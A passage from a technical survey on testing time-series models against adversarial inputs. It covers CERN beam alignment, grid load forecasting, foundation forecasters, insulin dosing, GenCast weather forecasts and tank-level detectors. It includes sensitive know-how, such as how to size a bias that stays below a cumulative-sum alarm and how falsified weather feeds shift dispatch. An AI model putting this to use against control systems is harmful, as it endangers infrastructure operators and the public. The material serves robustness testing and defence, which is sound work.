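Here $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the channel within the window, $u_t$ is the part both channels share, and $w_{t,c}$ is the channel's own part. The team chose 0.10 and 0.02 as a cautious upper limit on the noise after studying recordings from normal operation.

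The shared part of the noise matters because it moves both channels in the same direction, whereas alignment moves them in opposite directions. This noise can push the two channels apart by at most 0.04 standard deviations at any moment. A plain cap of 0.12 on each channel would allow 0.24, enough for an attack to partly fake or erase the pattern that marks the right angle.

The model has two weaknesses. It doesn't link successive readings, so it allows the beam noise to jump from its highest to its lowest value within a second. It also scales the budget to the spread of the signal, not to the noise. A window with a tall absorber peak therefore gets a larger budget than a quiet one, even though the electronics are no noisier.

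### Why normalized data have no room for a free change

Before the network receives a window, the software normalizes each channel by subtracting the window's mean $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z_t = \frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

It then pads the channel with zeros to 630 values. Public attack libraries perturb a network's input by default, so here they would change both the normalized values and the padding zeros.

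Such an attack produces impossible inputs, and the proof is short. In a window of $W$ readings, the normalized values always have a mean of 0, because

$$\frac{1}{W}\sum_{t}\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\mu-\mu}{\sigma} = 0$$

Dividing by $\sigma$ also gives the normalized values a standard deviation of exactly 1. If an attack adds $\eta$ to a single normalized value, the mean becomes $\eta/W$ instead of 0, so no signal could have produced this input. This holds for every nonzero $\eta$, so a smaller budget doesn't solve the problem.

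The window of readings (2, 2, 2, 6), for example, has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.73, so it normalizes to (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73). An attack on the normalized values might raise the last one to 1.85, which corresponds to a reading of about 6.2 under the original mean and standard deviation. But raising the reading from 6 to 6.2 also raises the mean and standard deviation, and the window normalizes to the same values as before. Changing the height of this peak therefore has no effect on the model, even though it would look useful in an attack on the normalized values.

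The zero padding gives an attack even more freedom. If a window has 130 readings, the other 500 positions in each channel are padding. The network averages over all 630 positions before assigning a label, so changes to the padding can have a large effect.

Fixed scaling doesn't cause this problem. If the software always subtracts the same mean and divides by the same standard deviation, every normalized value corresponds to some reading, and the tester only has to convert the budget. But normalizing each window separately is common in time-series classification. The problem probably also affects the early experiments on the UCR archive, because most series there are already normalized, and Ismail Fawaz's team changed the normalized values by up to 0.1.

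### Searching through the processing

Fink and colleagues put the noise model, the normalization and the padding into a layer they call a wrapper, which sits in front of the network. The search varies only $u$ and $w$. For each candidate, the wrapper computes the disturbed signal, normalizes it with its new mean and standard deviation, and sets the padding to zero, so every input that reaches the network comes from a possible signal. If a tester instead attacks the normalized values and then repairs the result by normalizing it again and resetting the padding to zero, the repair may undo the attack, as it does with the four readings above.

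PGD needs the gradient with respect to the readings, so the wrapper has to pass gradients back through the normalization. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the normalized values of one channel, the gradient with respect to its readings is

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(g - \overline{g} - z\,\overline{gz}\Big)$$

where a bar means the average over the window. Subtracting $\overline{g}$ removes the part of the gradient that would raise the whole window. Subtracting $z\,\overline{gz}$ removes the part that would stretch it. Normalization cancels both kinds of change, so neither can help an attacker. If the attacker of the four readings wants to raise only the last normalized value, then $g = (0, 0, 0, 1)$ and the formula gives zero for every reading. The search correctly finds nothing to gain there and looks elsewhere.

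The shared noise $u_t$ affects both channels, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients from the two, each multiplied by that channel's budget. Both $u$ and $w$ run from −1 to 1, which means that an ordinary L-infinity attack with a budget of 1 works without modification. The method requires only that a computer can differentiate each step. (Tools that try to prove robustness need more than this, and the division and square root in the normalization cause them trouble.)

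### What each omission did to the result

Fink and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test windows for which the attack fails to change the network's original label. A window with a wrong label therefore counts as robust if that label never changes. The network labels 93.9% of the 296 test windows correctly, which leaves 18 wrong. In the full test, 235 windows (0.794) kept their label. Up to 18 of these may have been wrong from the start, so the share that is both correct and stable lies between 0.733 and 0.794.

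The team ran the test with two public libraries, Foolbox and ART. They then converted the altered inputs back into signals, reran them through the real pipeline, and discarded any that broke the limits or no longer changed the label.

| Library | What the search ignored | Robust accuracy in the search | After the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | Nothing | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Foolbox | The link between the channels | 0.669 | 0.669 |
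| Foolbox | The link, the normalization and the padding | 0.095 | 0.767 |
| ART | Nothing | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| ART | Changes in the mean and standard deviation | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| ART | The padding | 0.716 | 0.919 |

A tester who ran Foolbox only on the network would have reported nine in ten windows as vulnerable, but 199 of the 268 apparent failures disappeared in the rerun.

The remaining 69 failures give a robust accuracy of 0.767. This is close to the correct 0.794, but the rerun checked only the padding and the cap on each channel, not the link between the channels, which is why it left 0.669 unchanged. The 0.767 should therefore be compared with 0.669. Under the same loose check, a search that included the processing found 98 failures, while the careless search found only 69 because it had spent its effort on impossible inputs. Filtering the careless test's results is therefore not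 a safe substitute for including the processing in the search.

The ART results have the same pattern without this complication. Ignoring the padding and then filtering finds 24 fewer failures than the full test, giving 0.919 instead of 0.838. Ignoring the processing makes the model look too fragile, and filtering afterwards makes it look too robust.

Even the results of the two full tests differ by 13 windows, although the team used the same PGD settings in both, so at least one library missed failures that the other found. A tester can reduce this error with little extra work by running both libraries and counting a window as failed if either one changes its label.

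Fink and colleagues then tried to make the network more robust through adversarial fine-tuning, that is, by training it further on windows perturbed with PGD.

| Noise limits (shared, own) | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| No noise (ordinary accuracy) | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| 0.05, 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| 0.10, 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| 0.20, 0.04 | 0.392 | 0.578 |

Fine-tuning protected 20 more windows at the main noise limit and 55 more at double that limit. Ordinary accuracy rose by one window, which is too small to count as an improvement. The test used the same kind of search as the training, so a different search might find failures that this one missed. Even with this search, 41 windows still changed their label at the main noise limit, and the team concluded that fully autonomous alignment is still difficult.

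The choice of perturbation limit had a larger effect than fine-tuning did. With the limit doubled, the original network got 119 fewer windows right, a drop more than twice as large as the gain from fine-tuning. If the true beam noise is twice the estimate, 0.862 is a large overestimate of the network's dependability.

### One altered value for each reading

So far each window has had its own perturbation. In operation the windows overlap, so an attack that perturbs each one separately can give the same reading different values in different windows.

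In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang rule this out by attaching the perturbation to the timestamp instead of the window. The reading $v_t$ gets a single change $p_t$, and every window takes its changes from the same list:

$$\delta_i = (p_i,\ p_{i+1},\ \ldots,\ p_{i+L-1}), \qquad |p_t| \le 0.1\,|v_t|$$

Here $L$ is the length of the window and $i$ is the time at which it starts. (The cap is a percentage of the reading, so it has the drawbacks of percentage caps described earlier.)

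If the software normalizes each window, the tester has to apply this rule to the raw readings. Suppose the next reading after (2, 2, 2, 6) is another 6, so the window becomes (2, 2, 6, 6). The mean is now 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalized value of the earlier 6 falls from 1.73 to 1.00, although the reading hasn't changed. Forcing the normalized values to match would create a new inconsistency.

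To find the best single change, Su and colleagues add up the gradients from all the windows that contain the reading:

$$g_t = \sum_{i=t-L+1}^{t} \nabla_{v_t} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The loss $L(\cdot)$ is the average squared error between the forecast $f(x_i+\delta_i)$ and the true future values $y_i$. The CERN wrapper does the same thing with noise that affects two channels, because the gradient of a variable that feeds several inputs is the sum of those inputs' gradients. Each step takes one gradient calculation per window, as in PGD. An earlier version of the method treated each timestamp separately and needed $L$ calculations per window.

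Suppose a reading appears in three windows, where its gradients are 3, −1 and −1. Attacking each window separately raises the reading in the first and lowers it in the other two. For a change of one unit, this appears to add 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 units of error. If the reading must have the same value in every window, the best attack raises it, which adds 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 unit. Picking one of the three separate changes at random and applying it to every window would lower the reading two times out of three, reducing the error by a third of a unit on average.

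Su and colleagues used that random choice to adapt existing attacks for comparison. They tested four forecasting networks, each of which used 96 readings to predict the next 96. On ETT, a dataset of electricity transformer readings, their method raised the average squared error by 10.9%, compared with 4.6% for adapted PGD. The strongest adapted attack, which used the same momentum technique as theirs to steady the search, raised it by 6.4%. Their method raised the error by 9.5% on road traffic data and by 25.7% on electricity consumption data, though the 25.7% average depends heavily on one network whose error rose by 55.6%.

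The advantage over other attacks is less impressive than it looks, because choosing at random among conflicting changes is a poor way to adapt an attack. In several cases the adapted attacks made the forecasts slightly better, as the example with three windows suggests. Averaging the conflicting changes would have made the comparison fairer.

A separate experiment gave a stronger result. The team let the older attacks give each reading a different value in every window that contained it. On the traffic data, the gradient-based attacks raised the error of one network, TimesNet, by 60% to 105%, while the consistent attack raised it by 15.5%. Most of the damage from the older attacks therefore depended on readings having several values at once, and a tester who reported that damage would have overstated the danger by a factor of about four to seven.

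The consistent perturbation also transferred better to networks that the attacker couldn't inspect, but its effect was small. A perturbation prepared on one network and applied to the other three raised the average error by 6.5% on the transformer data and 2.1% on the traffic data.

### Consistent perturbations that need the future

An attacker on a live system couldn't produce these perturbations, because the method uses data from as far as 191 steps ahead to choose one change. The sum for a reading at time $t$ includes windows that start as late as $t$ and end 95 steps later, and the loss for the last window also uses the true values of the next 96 steps. The transformer readings are hourly, so 191 steps is almost eight days.

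Su and colleagues argue that attacking each overlapping window separately is unrealistic because nobody can change a reading once the system has recorded it. Their own method gives each reading a single value in the finished data, but during the search it can revise earlier readings using later ones. It therefore represents someone who edits a stored history before a model processes it, or a tester who wants the worst case. The method is still useful for testing live systems because the changes it can choose from include every sequence a live attacker could make within the cap. If a thorough search with knowledge of later readings does little damage, a live attacker limited to the same changes should do little too. A successful attack doesn't show that a live attacker could succeed, because it may have depended on knowing later readings.

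*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the stricter problem of a live attacker, who sees only past readings and can change only future ones, while the model's decision depends on both. The attacker has to trade knowledge of the signal against the number of readings left to change. In a window of 600 readings, an attacker who watches the first 500 knows a great deal about the signal but can alter only the last 100, while one who starts at once can alter nearly all of them but has to guess what they will be.

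PGD is also too slow for many live systems. According to *ROOM* (2022), the live attack that observes the past and perturbs the future avoids this delay by using a network trained to imitate an ordinary offline attack. The offline attack has full knowledge of each input, while the network learns to produce similar perturbations from the past alone. A universal perturbation, which the attacker prepares in advance to work on many inputs, is even faster but doesn't depend on what the attacker observes.

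The attacker may also have only a few chances to act before somebody notices. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compares this to the secretary problem, in which an employer must accept or reject each candidate before meeting the next. The attacker likewise must decide whether to use one of $k$ attacks on the current item without knowing whether a better target will come. In that formulation, each item has its own value. With a sliding window, however, altering one reading can affect hundreds of outputs, so the value of altering it depends on what arrives later.

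### Choosing the moment to attack

*INTARG* attacks an electricity forecasting model only at selected moments. The model is a convolutional network that predicts the next reading from a short window of recent ones. A second component gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. The attacker records recent interval widths and perturbs the input only when the current interval is among the widest, for example the top 10%. The attacker updates this threshold as new readings arrive, so the full history isn't needed. The perturbation comes from a standard gradient attack such as FGSM or BIM.

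The tests used minute-by-minute data from one household and from 25 homes in the Austin, Texas, area. *INTARG* reports that its attack, which altered fewer than 10% of time steps, caused up to 2.42 times the forecast error of an attack that ran at a similar rate but chose its time steps without using the interval. This figure doesn't compare forecasts with and without an attack.

This makes a large difference because the two attacks struck at different moments, and the study measured the error only at those moments. The paper describes a wide interval as a sign of high confidence, but one ordinarily means the model is unsure. The attack therefore tends to strike when demand is hard to predict, often during peaks, and forecasts at those times would have been worse than usual even without the attack.

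The published errors suggest that this accounts for much of the 2.42. In the Austin homes, tripling the FGSM budget from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the selective attack's error by 12%, from 0.230 to 0.257, and the other attack's error by 64%, from 0.098 to 0.161. If both trends were linear down to a budget of zero, the error without any attack would be about 0.22 for the selected moments and about 0.07 for the others. The trends may not be linear, and reporting the error without an attack at the selected moments would have settled the question.

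It is also unclear whether *INTARG*'s perturbations could exist in a real stream. The attack perturbs the input at selected steps and leaves the other inputs clean. Unless the altered readings stay in the record, the same reading has one value in the 12:00 window and another in the 12:01 window. The usual forms of FGSM and BIM also need the true next reading to compute the loss, which a live attacker doesn't have yet. Su's perturbations are consistent across windows but require future readings, while *INTARG* selects steps without future readings but may not keep its perturbations consistent. A full test of a live attacker would have to fix each $p_t$ permanently, using only earlier data.

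### Errors that last

Consistency limits what an attack can do to any one window, but it also lets the effects of a change last. When a window of 300 readings advances by one reading, it keeps 299 of them, along with their perturbations. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) gives a bound on the change in a window's performance when an attacker can alter each item once. The bound is a sum over the items in the window, so one altered item adds to the bound of every window that contains it.

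Fink and colleagues call a run of wrongly changed labels an adversarial sequence if the perturbations agree wherever the windows overlap. With a window of 300 readings, an attacker can choose 900 numbers for a single window, three per reading, because each reading has one shared disturbance and one for each of the two channels. To extend the run by one window, the attacker must keep the numbers already chosen for the overlap and can choose only the three for the new reading. If no choice of those three keeps the label wrong, the run ends. The team treats a run that can't be extended beyond one window as spurious.

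Showing that no choice works is as hard as proving that a network is robust, so in practice a tester can report only the longest run that a particular attack found. One easier case is when the network is very confident in the wrong label and its output can't change quickly, because one new reading, whatever its value, may not be enough to restore the right label.

Because operators follow the trend across windows, a sudden jump in the probabilities would look suspicious. The team therefore also defines a smooth sequence, in which the network's three probabilities change by less than a small total $\kappa$ from one window to the next:

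$$\sum_{k=1}^{3}\big|C_k(\hat{X}_j) - C_k(\hat{X}_{j+1})\big| < \kappa$$

$C_k(\hat{X}_j)$ is the probability of label $k$ for the altered window $j$.

To look for such a sequence, the researchers optimized one perturbation of a whole scan to change as many labels as possible between windows 190 and 205. The correct label there was channeling, but with the perturbation the network consistently predicted a partial well, while the rest of the scan looked the same as before. The probability curve was lower but kept its general shape, and it changed smoothly even though the researchers hadn't required that. At one reading per second, the error would last about 16 seconds, so an operator could miss the right angle and have to repeat the scan.

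The team attacked only one scan, chosen because it contains all three labels. The result is evidence that plausible noise can hide the right angle for many windows in a row, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The search used the whole scan at once, as Su's method does. That is less of a problem here because the test is meant to find the worst noise and doesn't assume an attacker, though real noise is very unlikely to match that pattern by chance.

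A tester who repeats this on many scans should first express the noise limits in the detectors' own units. The CERN noise model sets its limits as multiples of the standard deviation within a window. The standard deviation changes as the window moves, so the same reading would have a different limit in each window.

### Signs that a test is invalid

A tester can check for most of these problems with a few lines of code. Each of the following is a reason to repair the test before reporting a result:

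- With the perturbation set to zero, the wrapped model and the deployed software give different outputs.
- A normalized window has a mean other than 0 or a standard deviation other than 1, beyond rounding error, or its padding contains anything but zeros.
- Many successful attacks stop working when the tester saves the altered raw signals and runs them through the deployed software.
- The same timestamp has different raw values in different windows.
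- In a test of a live attacker, replacing the later readings with other data changes an earlier perturbation.
- Robust accuracy stays level as the budget grows, which usually means that the search is failing.
- The errors with and without the attack come from different moments in the data.

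## Measuring the harm, from forecast error to damage

A forecast changes a little whenever its input does, so even in a valid test, the tester has to decide how much change matters. Most studies measure forecast error, but the people who run a grid or a treatment plant care more about what the altered forecast would lead them to do and what the consequences would be.

### Relative error and robustness curves

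Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested six time-series foundation models. These are large forecasting models that developers train once on many kinds of series and that users then apply to their own data without further training. (A different Zhang led the earlier study of vehicle tracks.) The team scored each attack by its relative error deviation, or RED:

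$$\mathrm{RED} = \frac{E_{\text{attacked}} - E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}}$$

Each $E$ is the average size of the error divided by the average size of the true values. A RED of 0 means the attack did not change the error, and a RED of 1 means it doubled the error. For a targeted attack, $E$ is the distance to the series the attacker wants, and the sign of RED is reversed. RED is then the share of the original distance that the attack closed, so 1 means the forecast matches the target exactly and a negative value means it moved away from the target.

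The study's step-by-step procedure contains a mistake. For untargeted attacks, it measures error against the model's own clean forecast, which makes $E_{\text{clean}}$ zero and the ratio meaningless. The published values are far too small to have been computed this way, so the team probably measured error against the actual future values.

The first version of the study, from May 2025, covers eight datasets, including solar power, electricity use, weather, road traffic and sales. The models forecast from 128 readings. The team attacked them with PGD and with a black-box method called SimBA, which tries one pattern of change at a time and keeps it if the error grows. PGD doesn't work on Chronos or TabPFN-TS because these two models sort readings into bins, which leaves no usable gradient. Averaged over the eight datasets, the results were:

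| Model | RED under PGD | RED under SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 | 2.2 |
| Moirai | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| UniTS | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TimeMoE | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 1.4 |
| Chronos | – | 0.4 |

TimesFM did worst by a wide margin. On the solar data, its RED under PGD was 48.8 and its clean error was 0.36, which implies that its error under attack was about 18 times the actual solar output. An error that large is easy to catch, since a solar farm can't produce many times its maximum power.

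SimBA did more than twice as much damage to TimeMoE as PGD did, although it uses less information. An attacker with full access can also run SimBA, so the low PGD figure reflects a poor search rather than a robust model. Zhang's team suspects the cause is the model's gating, which sends each input through only part of the network and may disrupt the gradient. Chronos and TabPFN-TS were tested only with black-box attacks, so their scores are not fairly comparable with the 33.1 for TimesFM.

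RED also makes accurate models look fragile, because a small clean error in the denominator inflates the ratio. The team therefore added robustness curves, which plot a model's error under attack at each perturbation budget and show which of two models would be more accurate under the same attack.

The true worst-case harm never decreases as the attacker's budget grows, because a larger budget also allows every smaller perturbation. In some of the targeted attacks, however, the forecast ended further from the target once the budget passed a certain size. The researchers attributed this to oversteering. Whatever the cause, the attacker could still have used the smaller perturbation, so the search failed to find the worst case at the larger budget.

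The budget axis depends on the unit of measurement, because the May version caps the change to each reading at $\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{var}(x)$, and variance has squared units. For an electricity load with a standard deviation of 2 MW, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives a cap of 0.5 × 4 = 2 MW. If someone records the same load in kilowatts, the standard deviation is 2,000, the variance is 4 million and the cap is 2 million kW, or 2,000 MW, which is a thousand times larger. The problem disappears if the software first scales the series to a standard deviation of 1.

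In their December 2025 revision, Zhang and colleagues describe the budgets as normalized, which could describe either formula, so a tester who borrows them should confirm that the cap scales with the standard deviation. Even if it does, the values of $\varepsilon$ in the May results, 0.25 to 1, allow each reading to move by up to a full standard deviation of the series, which is far more than noise for most sensors.

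### Where in the history an attack works

The readings just before the forecast had the most influence. Zhang's group ranked the 128 readings by gradient size and counted how often each came in the top 25. The latest readings did so most often. This helps an attacker working in real time, who can alter only new readings.

A longer history made the forecasts more accurate on clean data but more vulnerable to attack. When PGD could alter half of the readings, extending the history from 128 to 512 readings raised the error more than sevenfold. But the attacker could then alter 256 readings instead of 64, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a longer history from that of a bigger attack.

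The December revision also reports that perturbations made for one model transferred poorly to others. This poor transfer would protect a company whose model is secret, but the models in this study are public downloads. An attacker who knows which one a company uses may have an exact copy, unless the company has fine-tuned it.

Targeted attacks are closer to what an attacker might want. PGD attacks meant to rescale, flip or tilt TimesFM's whole forecast closed 58–80% of the distance to the target on average. Attacks meant to shift only part of its forecast closed 27–47%, and similar attacks on TimeMoE and UniTS left their forecasts further from the target than they started. These results suggest that changing a whole forecast is easier than creating a false dip at a particular hour.

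A forecast's closeness to the attacker's target can be a misleading measure of an attack's success. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacked the forecaster PatchTST and, on electricity data, cut the average distance between its forecast and the target from 0.247 to 0.154. The target was the true future with every value raised by a tenth of its absolute size. If the data had a standard deviation of about 1, as is usual after normalization, the target was at most about 0.1 from the truth on average. The clean forecast must then have been at least about 0.147 from the truth, so an attack that hit the target perfectly would have made the forecast more accurate.

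### Faults with a structure

Independent random noise is the easiest disturbance to add to a test, but equipment often fails in other ways. A sensor sticks at one value, or a network drops whole blocks of data during the emergency they would have recorded. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of four such faults and tests 21 forecasting models on it. The benchmark inserts the faults into transformer, electricity-use and weather recordings at five levels of severity, placing each fault in a stretch of history that strongly affects the forecast. The models predicted 96 steps from 336 readings.

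| Fault | Median increase in squared error |
|---|---|
| A brief shock that also arrives at the wrong time | 3.7% |
| Channels that normally move together stop doing so | 0.1% |
| A new trend, cycle and volatility, with data missing around the change | about 18,000% |
| A faulty sensor whose error spreads to other channels | about 1,400% |

For the first two faults, the models ranked almost the same as on clean data, with rank correlations above 0.9. For the other two, the correlation was close to zero. Accuracy on clean data therefore gives a buyer almost no indication of how a forecaster will rank under a severe fault.

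The benchmark's three foundation models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, ranked 2nd, 11th and 13th on clean data. (The paper's abstract says foundation models had the highest clean accuracy, but its own results put a smaller network, N-BEATS, first.) Under faults, the three had the highest average errors. A few extreme cases account for much of these high averages, since the same models ranked 18th, 17th and 10th by median degradation.

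Ratios cause the same problem here as RED did. N-BEATS forecast more accurately than another network, FEDformer, both with and without faults. Under faults, its average squared error was 21.6, compared with 24.3 for FEDformer. Yet its error had grown by a factor of 55 and FEDformer's by only 23, because FEDformer's error was much higher to begin with. The paper's claim that accurate models tend to be less robust also relies on relative degradation, so differences in starting error may explain part of that tendency.

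The benchmark's choice of correct answer is more debatable. Zhao and colleagues altered only the history and kept the recorded future as the truth. If the altered history has a new upward trend, a model that continues the trend scores badly because the recorded future doesn't contain it. This is fair if the trend is a sensor error. But Zhao and colleagues describe the two severe faults as changes to the process itself, in which case the recorded future would be wrong. Tests on vehicle tracks have the same problem when altering a track changes the correct prediction.

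This scoring favors models that respond little to their input. A forecaster that always predicted the long-run average would appear perfectly robust. The two models with the lowest error ratios were the recurrent networks LSTM and GRU. Their errors grew by 7% and 14% on average, but on clean data their errors were 63% and 51% higher than that of N-BEATS.

Many of the faults were also very large. A naive forecaster that repeats the last reading had an average squared error of 129.5. The data had a standard deviation of 1, so the typical error was about 11 standard deviations, and the last reading must often have been far outside the normal range. A simple range check would have rejected many of these inputs. The benchmark also doesn't compare the faults with random noise of the same size, so it can't establish how much of the damage comes from a fault's structure and how much from its magnitude.

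### Equal errors, unequal costs

Error measures treat a forecast that is too high the same as one that is equally too low, but the two mistakes have very different costs for a grid operator. Suppose the load on a hypothetical grid will be 500 MW over the next hour. If the forecast is too high, unneeded generating capacity costs $20 per megawatt-hour. If it is too low, the operator can call on 20 MW of reserve at an extra $200 per megawatt-hour. Beyond that, customers lose power, at an assumed cost of $10,000 per undelivered megawatt-hour.

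| Forecast | Error | Squared error | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 MW | +30 MW | 900 | $600 |
| 480 MW | −20 MW | 400 | $4,000 |
| 470 MW | −30 MW | 900 | $104,000 |
| 470 MW, with 40 MW of reserve | −30 MW | 900 | $6,000 |

The two 30 MW errors are equal when squared, but one costs 173 times as much as the other. The damage also jumps once the reserve runs out. The first 20 MW of the shortfall cost $4,000, and the next 10 MW cost $100,000. With 40 MW of reserve, the same forecast would have cost $6,000.

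A tester who wants to measure this has to follow the forecast into the decision it leads to. Let $a(x)$ be the action the operator takes when the model's input is $x$, and let $C(a, y)$ be the cost of that action when the outcome is $y$. The harm from a perturbation is

$$H(\delta) = C\big(a(x+\delta),\,y\big) - C\big(a(x),\,y\big)$$

The outcome $y$ is the same in both terms because false data about the load don't change the load.

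The attack has to search for the largest cost, rather than for the largest forecast error with the result converted into dollars afterwards. Suppose the budget allows an attacker to push an accurate forecast up by 35 MW or down by 30 MW. A search for the largest squared error selects the upward push, since 1,225 is more than 900, and finds only $700 of damage. A search for the largest cost selects the downward push, which causes $104,000 of damage. Gradients may not help much in this search, because decisions such as whether to start a power station are all or nothing, so the cost often stays the same as the forecast changes and then jumps. Testing many candidate perturbations through the real decision software is slower but avoids this problem.

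*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) traces an attack from forecast error to its effects on grid operation. The attacker falsifies the temperature in an online weather feed and doesn't need to know anything about the forecasting model or the grid. The altered temperatures pushed the load forecast in a chosen direction. This error affects dispatch, the operator's decision about which power stations run and at what output. The paper found that the attack could raise operating costs and cause power shortages that force the operator to disconnect customers.

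In insulin dosing, the harm from a forecast error also depends on its direction. In another invented example, a pump aims for a blood glucose level of 110 mg/dL and gives one unit of insulin for every 50 mg/dL the predicted level is above that. The patient's level is heading for 200, so the right dose is 1.8 units. If the model predicts 260, which is 60 too high, the pump gives 3 units and the level falls to 50, which is dangerously low. If it predicts 140, which is 60 too low, the pump gives 0.6 units and the level settles at 170, which is too high but seldom an emergency.

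Doctors have had a way to assess the harm from glucose measurement errors since 1987, when Clarke and colleagues published an error grid for home glucose meters. The grid sorts pairs of true and measured values into five zones according to how the patient would respond. Errors in one zone lead to no treatment or harmless treatment, while errors in the worst zone lead a patient to treat high glucose as low or the reverse. A tester can count how many predictions an attack moves into the dangerous zones. The grid doesn't include an insulin pump's safeguards, such as a limit on each dose, so a full test has to run those too.

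### A false storm in one place

In weather forecasting, a false warning may do more damage than an increase in average forecast error. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, Google's global weather model, in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. GenCast takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere and forecasts the next state by repeatedly refining random noise.

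Their objective selects a region, such as the grid points around London, and a quantity there, such as the lowest wind speed. An attacker who raises the lowest wind speed in the region raises the wind everywhere in it. The forecast for the rest of the world can stay much the same, so the attack could fail to show up in a global average of the error.

The perturbation of each weather variable must average zero and have a standard deviation below a limit that is smaller than the variable's expected variation. Within those limits, changing about 0.1% of the measurements was enough to create false extremes of rain, wind and heat. The researchers also altered the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina so that it appeared to miss New Orleans. They judged success by whether the forecast would trigger a warning system, which is much closer to harm than a squared error. Under ideal conditions, fewer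 than 3.1% of their attempts to detect the false observations succeeded.

Imgrund and colleagues compare the scale of their attack to tampering with a single satellite. However, they changed the model's gridded input directly, while a satellite operator controls only some of the observations used to produce it. Before the model runs, software blends those observations with readings from balloons, aircraft, ships and other satellites, and with an earlier short-range forecast. This blending might weaken or distort a perturbation, much as a filter does in a heart monitor. The result is strong evidence that GenCast is sensitive to small input errors, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could exploit this through one satellite.

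For a false forecast to cause damage, people must also believe it. Forecasters who run a conventional physics model alongside GenCast would notice that only one of the two models predicts a hurricane. Attacking the model can't show whether they would then hold back the warning, because that depends on the forecasters.

### Harm that builds up below the alarm

So far the harm has come from single forecasts. An attacker can also do damage slowly, with changes so small that no single one sets off an alarm. Engineers look for such changes with a cumulative-sum detector, which keeps a running total of how far the residuals exceed a small allowance:

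$$S_t = \max\big(0,\ S_{t-1} + |r_t| - d\big), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_t > T$$

Here $r_t$ is the residual at step $t$, $d$ is the allowance, or slack, and $T$ is the threshold. Ordinary noise is usually smaller than $d$, so the total keeps returning to zero. A persistent error larger than $d$ makes the total climb.

An attacker who knows $d$ and $T$ can choose a bias that stays hidden for exactly as long as needed. A bias of $d + T/n$ adds $T/n$ to the total at each step, so the total reaches $T$ after $n$ steps without exceeding it. With $d = 0.5$ cm, $T = 10$ cm and $n = 100$, the bias is 0.6 cm a step. If the process adds these errors up, the total after 100 steps is 60 cm. In general it is

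$$n\left(d + \frac{T}{n}\right) = nd + T$$

Over a long attack, the slack $d$ matters much more than the threshold $T$. In this example, halving $T$ reduces the hidden total from 60 to 55 cm, while halving $d$ reduces it to 35 cm. An attacker who keeps the bias at exactly 0.5 cm never sets off the alarm.

Whether the errors add up depends on how the detector calculates the expected reading. For example, a detector might predict the level in a water tank by adding the net inflow since the last reading to the last reported level, then compare that prediction with the new reading. If the reported level falls another 0.6 cm below the true level each minute, the residual stays at 0.6 cm because each prediction starts from the previous false reading. After 100 minutes, the reported level is 60 cm too low.

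If the detector instead calculates the level from the flow meters alone, starting from a trusted measurement, the residuals grow to 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 cm and so on. The running total passes 10 cm in the seventh minute, when the gauge is only 4.2 cm wrong. However, flow meter errors also accumulate, so operators have to reset the calculation regularly, and each reset is only as trustworthy as the measurement it uses.

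Neither version helps if the attacker can leave the residual at zero, as in the linear model of the power grid.

### Weighing hidden harm against false alarms

Detectors are usually scored by the share of attacks they catch at a given rate of false alarms. This score can't compare detectors against an attacker who knows the threshold and stays below it, because every detector misses those attacks. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) instead plot the greatest deviation an attacker can cause without detection against the average time between false alarms. A better detector allows less hidden damage without more frequent false alarms.

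For example, suppose the tank sensor gives one reading a minute, and the residuals are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 cm. A simple detector raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds its limit. The attacker replaces the readings outright, so ordinary noise doesn't affect the attack.

| Detector | Average time between false alarms | Greatest hidden error after an hour |
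|---|---|---|
| Single residual above 0.9 cm | 6 hours | 54 cm |
| Single residual above 1.2 cm | 11 days | 72 cm |
| Cumulative sum, $d$ = 0.5 cm and $T$ = 1.2 cm | at least 2 months | 31 cm |

With the simple detector, operators must choose between frequent false alarms and a larger hidden error. The cumulative sum gives fewer false alarms and a smaller hidden error. The 10 cm threshold in the earlier example was far higher than this noise requires, but lowering it to 1.2 cm would reduce the hidden total over 100 minutes only from 60 to 51 cm.

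Real residuals are often correlated, which shortens the time between false alarms, especially for a cumulative sum. A tester should therefore measure that time on recordings of normal operation instead of calculating it from a Gaussian distribution. Estimating an interval of two months takes a year or more of data, and the estimate is still rough because it rests on only a few false alarms.

### Safety limits as a measure

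A gauge that reads 60 cm too low may or may not cause a flood. If the tank's rim is at 150 cm and the pump stops when the gauge reads 80 cm, the water reaches 140 cm and stays in the tank. If the pump stops at a reading of 100 cm, the tank overflows because the water would have to reach 160 cm first. Engineers can test for this by specifying conditions that must never occur, such as an overflow, and checking whether an attack causes them.

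Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. It combines limits on measured quantities with words about time, such as "always" and "eventually within five minutes". It also gives each requirement a numerical margin, which is positive when the system meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't. For the rule that the level $h$ must always stay below 150 cm during the next hour, the margin is

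$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 60}\,(150 - h_t)$$

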